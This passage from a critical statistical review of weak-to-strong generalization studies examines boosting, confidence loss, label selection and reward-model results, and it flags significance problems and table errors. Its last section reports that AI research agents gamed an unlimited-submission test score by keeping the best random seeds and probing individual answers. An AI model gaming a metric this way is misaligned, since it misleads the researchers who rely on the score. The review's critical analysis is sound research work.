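| MMLU college mathematics (100) | 33.00, 37.00 | 4 | 46.00, 47.00 | 1 | 47.50 |

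The gains in college mathematics are four questions and one question, and the student's gain in high-school mathematics is three, so by the six-question rule none of them can be significant. The other MMLU gains could be significant only if boosting made the model miss very few questions it had previously answered correctly: at most one for the supervisor in elementary mathematics, two for the supervisor in high-school mathematics and four for the student in elementary mathematics.

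Pooling the three subjects would give a better test. Across all three, the supervisor answered 19 more of the 748 questions correctly than the single model did. This gain is significant if the supervisor missed no more than 32 questions that the single model got right, which anyone with both models' answers could quickly check.

The gains on ARC and QuaRTz are much more convincing. The QuaRTz supervisor's gain of 31 questions would be about 2.1 standard errors even if the single model and the ensemble made their mistakes independently. They surely share many mistakes, since the ensemble contains the single model, so the figure is probably higher. The QuaRTz student's gain is significant if its two versions disagree on less than about 19% of the questions, which is plausible for models with 85% to 88% accuracy. On ARC, the disagreement must be below about 26% for the supervisor and 11% for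 the student. Two students with 57% to 59% accuracy may well disagree on more than 11% of the questions, in which case the student's gain would not be significant.

The ensemble's labels give the Qwen2.5-7B student most of the accuracy gain that true labels would. Trained only on the supervisor's correctly labeled half of QuaRTz, the model scores 83.47%. Adding the single supervisor's labels for the other half raises this by 1.5 points, adding the ensemble's labels raises it by 4.6, and adding the true labels raises it by 5.3. On ARC, the corresponding gains are 0.7, 2.7 and 3.4 points.

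These results have no error bars. Some entries must be averages over an unstated number of runs, since no single run can score 47.5% on 100 questions. Fine-tuned Qwen models have varied by several points between seeds in other experiments, so a gain of two or three points has to be repeated before anyone can credit it to the method.

A few of the published numbers also need correcting. For Math-MC's hard questions, the main table gives the supervisor's scores as 33% and 37%. These match the college mathematics row and look like a copying error, since a table in the appendix gives 50.16% for the single supervisor. Agrawal and colleagues report a student gain of 1.17 points on these questions, but the student scores in the table, 55.86% and 59.74%, differ by 3.88 points. The 1.17 points are the remaining gap between the student and the ceiling, so they understate the gain. They also swap the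 students' gains in elementary and high-school mathematics.

### Boosting that barely helped

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tried boosting on SciQ in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*. Their supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model, and they tested on 2,000 yes-or-no items. They built three-model ensembles with AdaBoost and with gradient boosting, in which each new model corrects the ensemble's remaining errors.

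| Supervisor | Its accuracy | GPT-2 Medium student | GPT-2 Large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| AdaBoost | 68.6 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 69.5 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 67.9 |

Of the six students taught by ensembles, one improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. A single score on this test has a standard error of about one point, so none of the changes is strong evidence of a real effect. That estimate is rough because the items come in pairs, a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions.

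AdaBoost achieved so little because its later models were weak. The first model had 68.5% accuracy, the second 63.8% and the third 52.0%, close to chance. Sang and colleagues found that the later models could hardly reduce their training loss, because reweighting had concentrated their training on a few difficult examples atypical of the task. EnsemW2S reweights even more strongly. The missed examples make up half of the next model's training weight in two-class AdaBoost, whereas in EnsemW2S their share is ε_pre, which can be much more than half.

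On the same SciQ task, Agrawal and colleagues found clear gains from AdaBoost with the same four GPT-2 models, but from a much lower starting point. Their single supervisor scored about 61%, and its students scored 59.0%, 59.1% and 62.0%. Even in their best rounds, the boosted students reached only 64.1%, 65.7% and 66.3%, below what Sang and colleagues' students scored without boosting. The two groups may have used different test questions and amounts of training data, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But part of the gain in the later paper may have made up for a poorly trained first supervisor.

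Sang and colleagues had more success with bagging, which trains models separately on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. Using 17 small GPT-2 models instead of one raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, and two of its three students improved, by 1.9 and 1.2 points. But a single GPT-2 of the same kind scored 68.5% in the boosting experiment, in what they describe as the same setup. That 2.4-point difference between single models is larger than any gain they got from boosting, and the 17 models together beat the better single model by only 0.4 points.

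## Weak-to-strong studies with more room to measure

In many of the Pythia experiments, the supervisor and the ceiling were only a few points apart, so noise could easily hide an effect of boosting or look like one. Other researchers chose easier questions, better supervisors or much larger students. Some got gaps of 25 points or more, while others got gaps of less than one point.

### Two options and a large difference in size

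Burns and colleagues created wide gaps by pairing models of very different sizes. Their largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as their smallest. For the 22 language tasks, they presented each multiple-choice question with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and asked the model whether each answer was correct. A model that always gives the same reply therefore scores exactly 50%.

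To avoid choosing methods that only suited their tests, they tuned the methods on eight of the language tasks, using smaller models, and kept the largest model and about half of the tasks out of development.

With ordinary training on weak labels, the PGR on language tasks stayed above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, it was only about 0.1. The best method for language tasks was a confidence loss, which changes the training objective to favor confident answers from the student even when they differ from the supervisor's. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly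 0.8.

The median across tasks is a sensible summary because a few tasks with tiny gaps and extreme ratios hardly affect it. But the charts identify the tasks only by number, for confidentiality, so readers can't look up how many test questions each result is based on.

One comparison by Burns and colleagues helps separate luck from a real effect. On language tasks with large gaps, PGR was about 15 points higher when they stopped training at the student's best score on the true test answers than when they stopped according to the weak labels. Part of that difference must come from luck in picking the best score, and they note that their best scores may be slightly overstated for this reason. With the confidence loss, however, the same choice added only about 5 points. Luck should add about the same amount with or without the confidence loss, so most of the 15 points probably reflect a real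 decline as students trained for too long begin to copy their supervisor's mistakes.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports accuracies on three of the same tasks. On SciQ, a GPT-2 supervisor scored 64.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on true answers scored 93.4%. The gap is 28.7 points, so a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by only 0.035. After ordinary training on weak labels, the student scored 77.9%, for a PGR of 0.46. With a better supervisor, which scored 83.8%, the PGR was almost the same (0.45), but the student's gain over its supervisor fell from 13.2 points to 4.3, which is much harder to measure.

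Small differences between methods can still be unreliable when the gap is wide. Lang and colleagues let the student use its own answers on questions it probably knows, and it scored 83.3% on SciQ, compared with 82.2% for a student trained with the confidence loss. The scores are consistent with a test of 1,000 questions, so the lead is 11 questions. That lead could be significant only if the two students disagreed on at most about 3% of the test.

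### One pair of models on many tasks

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models. Qwen1.5-0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, on 25 datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores, so there was no gap to recover. On all the other 21, the student beat its supervisor.

EleutherAI's results are better evidence than the 14 improvements in 15 pairs that Agrawal and colleagues found on ARC, because they come from different questions and separate training runs. A fair coin would land heads 21 times in a row about once in two million tries. But all of EleutherAI's results come from one pair of models, and they compare students with their supervisors, a much larger difference than the one between two training methods.

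EleutherAI measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model that labels too many items correct loses accuracy, but its AUC doesn't fall as long as it still ranks the items well. A PGR computed from AUC can therefore differ from one computed from accuracy for the same models.

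The team also tried about ten changes to the method, including other training objectives, removing suspicious labels and having the student relabel its own training data. None consistently helped. The most promising was again the confidence loss, which beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. A test that counts only wins and losses gives a two-sided p-value of 0.027 for that result. EleutherAI's own tests, which take the size of each difference into account, gave one-sided p-values of 0.135 and 0.079.

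The tests give different results because the confidence loss did better on most tasks but only by a little, and on some of the five tasks where it did worse, the gap was comparatively large. It may help on most tasks without raising the average. Even the p-value of 0.027 would not be significant after correcting for the roughly ten methods tried. The result does not contradict the large improvement that Burns and colleagues found, because their charts show little effect for models of about this size.

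### A small gap far from chance

The gap may be hard to measure even when supervisors score well above chance. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six datasets of human and AI preferences. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. The supervisors scored between 69% and 89%, where chance is 50%, but the average gap was only 2.2 points and the largest was 5.3. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, which probably limits the gap even for a good model.

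The table compares some of these gaps with others, in points of accuracy:

| Experiment | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap | Change in PGR if the student scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues, SciQ | 64.70 | 93.40 | 28.70 | 0.03 |
| Lang and colleagues, BoolQ | 64.91 | 89.91 | 25.00 | 0.04 |
| Le and colleagues, Llama on HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 79.34 | 5.31 | 0.19 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Pythia-70M and 410M on ARC | 25.3 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
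| Le and colleagues, Qwen on Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.31 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Le and colleagues, Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.05 | 0.08 | 12.5 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 1,222 test pairs, the gap is a single pair. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% there for training with the confidence loss, based on a gain of 1.23 points, or 15 pairs. They also report the student's raw gain over its supervisor, which does not depend on the gap.

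Different ways of averaging these ratios give very different results. With ordinary training on weak labels, the average student finished 1.0 point below the ceiling. Dividing the average gain of 1.2 points by the average gap of 2.2 gives 0.54, which is consistent with that shortfall. The mean of the twelve PGRs is 1.41, which wrongly suggests that the typical student far surpassed the ceiling.

Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, a method that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. Students trained with ANCHOR scored on average 0.1 points above the ceiling. The gap between weak and true labels is so small that the comparison provides little evidence of how well either method would work with a poor supervisor.

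The published error bars don't resolve this, because it is unclear how far to trust them. About two in five of the 216 standard deviations in the accuracy table are exactly 0.72 or 0.77 points, and none is above 0.77. Standard deviations from three seeds normally vary much more than that.

The students lost more accuracy when Le and colleagues tested them on a different dataset from the one they had trained on. Depending on the method, the students scored 5 to 8 points below a model trained on true labels from the new dataset. Training on true labels from the old dataset would still have lost 5.2 points, so the weak labels added 0.2 to 2.8.

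### What the student knew before training

A student can also beat its supervisor without learning anything from it, so checking for learning requires the student's score before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports this score for each student. Its scores are average accuracies over five multiple-choice tests, including ARC-Challenge. The supervisor, OLMo2-1B, scored 43.1%. The student, OLMo2-13B, scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels.

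The student's PGR is 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 with no training at all. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the student's progress from its own starting point:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

By this measure, the weak labels recovered only 12% of what true labels would have added. Both ratios are valid, but PGR compares the student with its supervisor, while recovery measures what the training contributed, even if it mostly taught the answer format. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors scored lower than the same models without training.

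Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved the labels by discarding most of them. They used MMLU questions with known answers to train a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether its answer was right. They then used this network to select labels on the other tests. The supervisor Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.6% on average, but about 98% of the selected labels were correct. So a supervisor with low accuracy can still provide good labels if there is a reliable way to choose which ones to keep. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels their supervisors were most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy on two-option questions.

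Across eight supervisor-student pairs, students trained on the selected labels scored from 0.6 points below to 0.9 points above students trained on true labels. In an exact paired test, the difference was not significant in five pairs. The selected labels were significantly better in one pair, and the true labels in two. Students trained on the selected labels scored 1.0 to 6.2 points higher than students trained on randomly chosen weak labels.

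Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a kind of ensemble, keeping only the examples on which two supervisors agreed. Compared with random selection, this filtering helped five students and hurt three, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Like the boosting results, this gives little reason to expect a reliable gain from adding supervisors.

Their mathematics experiments include a supervisor that scored 4.27% on AIME, a competition for high-school students. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never works. After correcting for chance, this score is about 4.2%, compared with about 2.7% for a score of 27% on a four-option test. The supervisor's labels were for a different set of problems, and about 69% of the selected labels were correct. Students trained on these labels scored 22.0% and 26.6% on AIME, within a percentage point of students trained on true answers.

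GPQA would be a closer match for hard four-option tests, but results on it are harder to interpret. *CritICL* (2026) describes a method that adds examples of weaker models' mistakes to the prompt of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without training it, and reports improvement in all four scientific domains it examined. A two-sided sign test on four improvements out of four gives p = 0.125. Even with all 448 GPQA questions, a domain has only 112 on average. If the old and new prompts give different results on 20% of those, the minimum detectable gain is about 12 points. The method also changes only the prompt, so the result would not show how well a model learns from weak labels.

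### When the less accurate supervisor teaches more

Researchers usually judge supervisors by accuracy because it is easy to measure. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically why judging them this way can fail. A student picks up only the errors that it can represent as a pattern. If a supervisor mislabels every question that contains the word "not", the student may learn to do the same. Scattered, random mistakes follow no rule that the student could learn, so it will tend to average them out.

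For the simplest student they consider, the supervisor's mean squared error splits into an inherited part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it cannot. The student's own error is

student error = ceiling error + inherited part

so the student improves on its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than the ceiling's error. Supervisors with equal errors can therefore produce very different students. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

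Another of their examples shows a problem with judging supervisors by PGR. The ceiling's error is 1 in both rows:

| | Supervisor's error | Student's error | PGR, computed from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 4.25 | −0.44 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 8.25 | 0.29 |

The first student scores much higher than the second, even though the first does worse than its supervisor and the second recovers part of the gap. The second has a higher PGR mainly because its supervisor is so weak. To choose between supervisors, a researcher should compare the students' own scores.

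Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data alone cannot generally determine which supervisor is best for a student. Choosing one requires some true labels, but the number depends on how many candidate supervisors there are, not on the student's size. In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value was 0.70 with unstructured errors and 0.34 with structured errors.

The theory is consistent with the results on the hard QuaRTz questions, where boosting made labels slightly less accurate but most students still improved. Burns and colleagues also found in early experiments that students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. But Li and Cai assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, and they tested the theory only on synthetic data. Fine-tuning a language model does not generally meet those assumptions,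 so luck remains a plausible explanation for the QuaRTz gains.

### Agents with unlimited access to the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of AI agents that search for better ways to train on weak labels. The researchers chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student because the supervisor beat random guessing and the gap between the two models was substantial. Every task is a choice between two options, such as picking the better of two chat replies.

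Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers' 0.23 is below the 0.5 that Burns and colleagues report as typical for language tasks, but the reward models in that study, whose task is more similar, recovered only about 0.1. The chat test also included questions from datasets that none of the models had trained on, which makes the two studies harder to compare.

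The agents never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR, so the test set in effect became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Some agents also worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

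We can roughly estimate how much these tricks could add. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the gap is 20 points, and scores from equally good seeds have a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 100 seeds would then beat the average by about 1.25 points, which adds 0.06 to the PGR. Learning five answers would add at most 0.025. Both effects are far too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, though many small advantages could add up over 800 hours. The same tricks could easily explain the difference between two methods that score 0.90 and 0.95.

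Averaging predictions may explain part of some results. One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the predictions of 16 trained students. If the ceiling is a single model, the ensemble has an advantage over it that is unrelated to how well the students learned from weak labels.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, where the student's answers before training, which the method relied on, were much worse. These trials are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not searched for methods on those tasks.

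Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data. The idea had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, but its best version gained half a point on Sonnet 4, which they describe as within the noise. If the old and new models disagreed on 10% of the test, detecting a half-point gain with 80% power would take about 31,000 questions. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they had it choose between two replies with a single letter, A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels.
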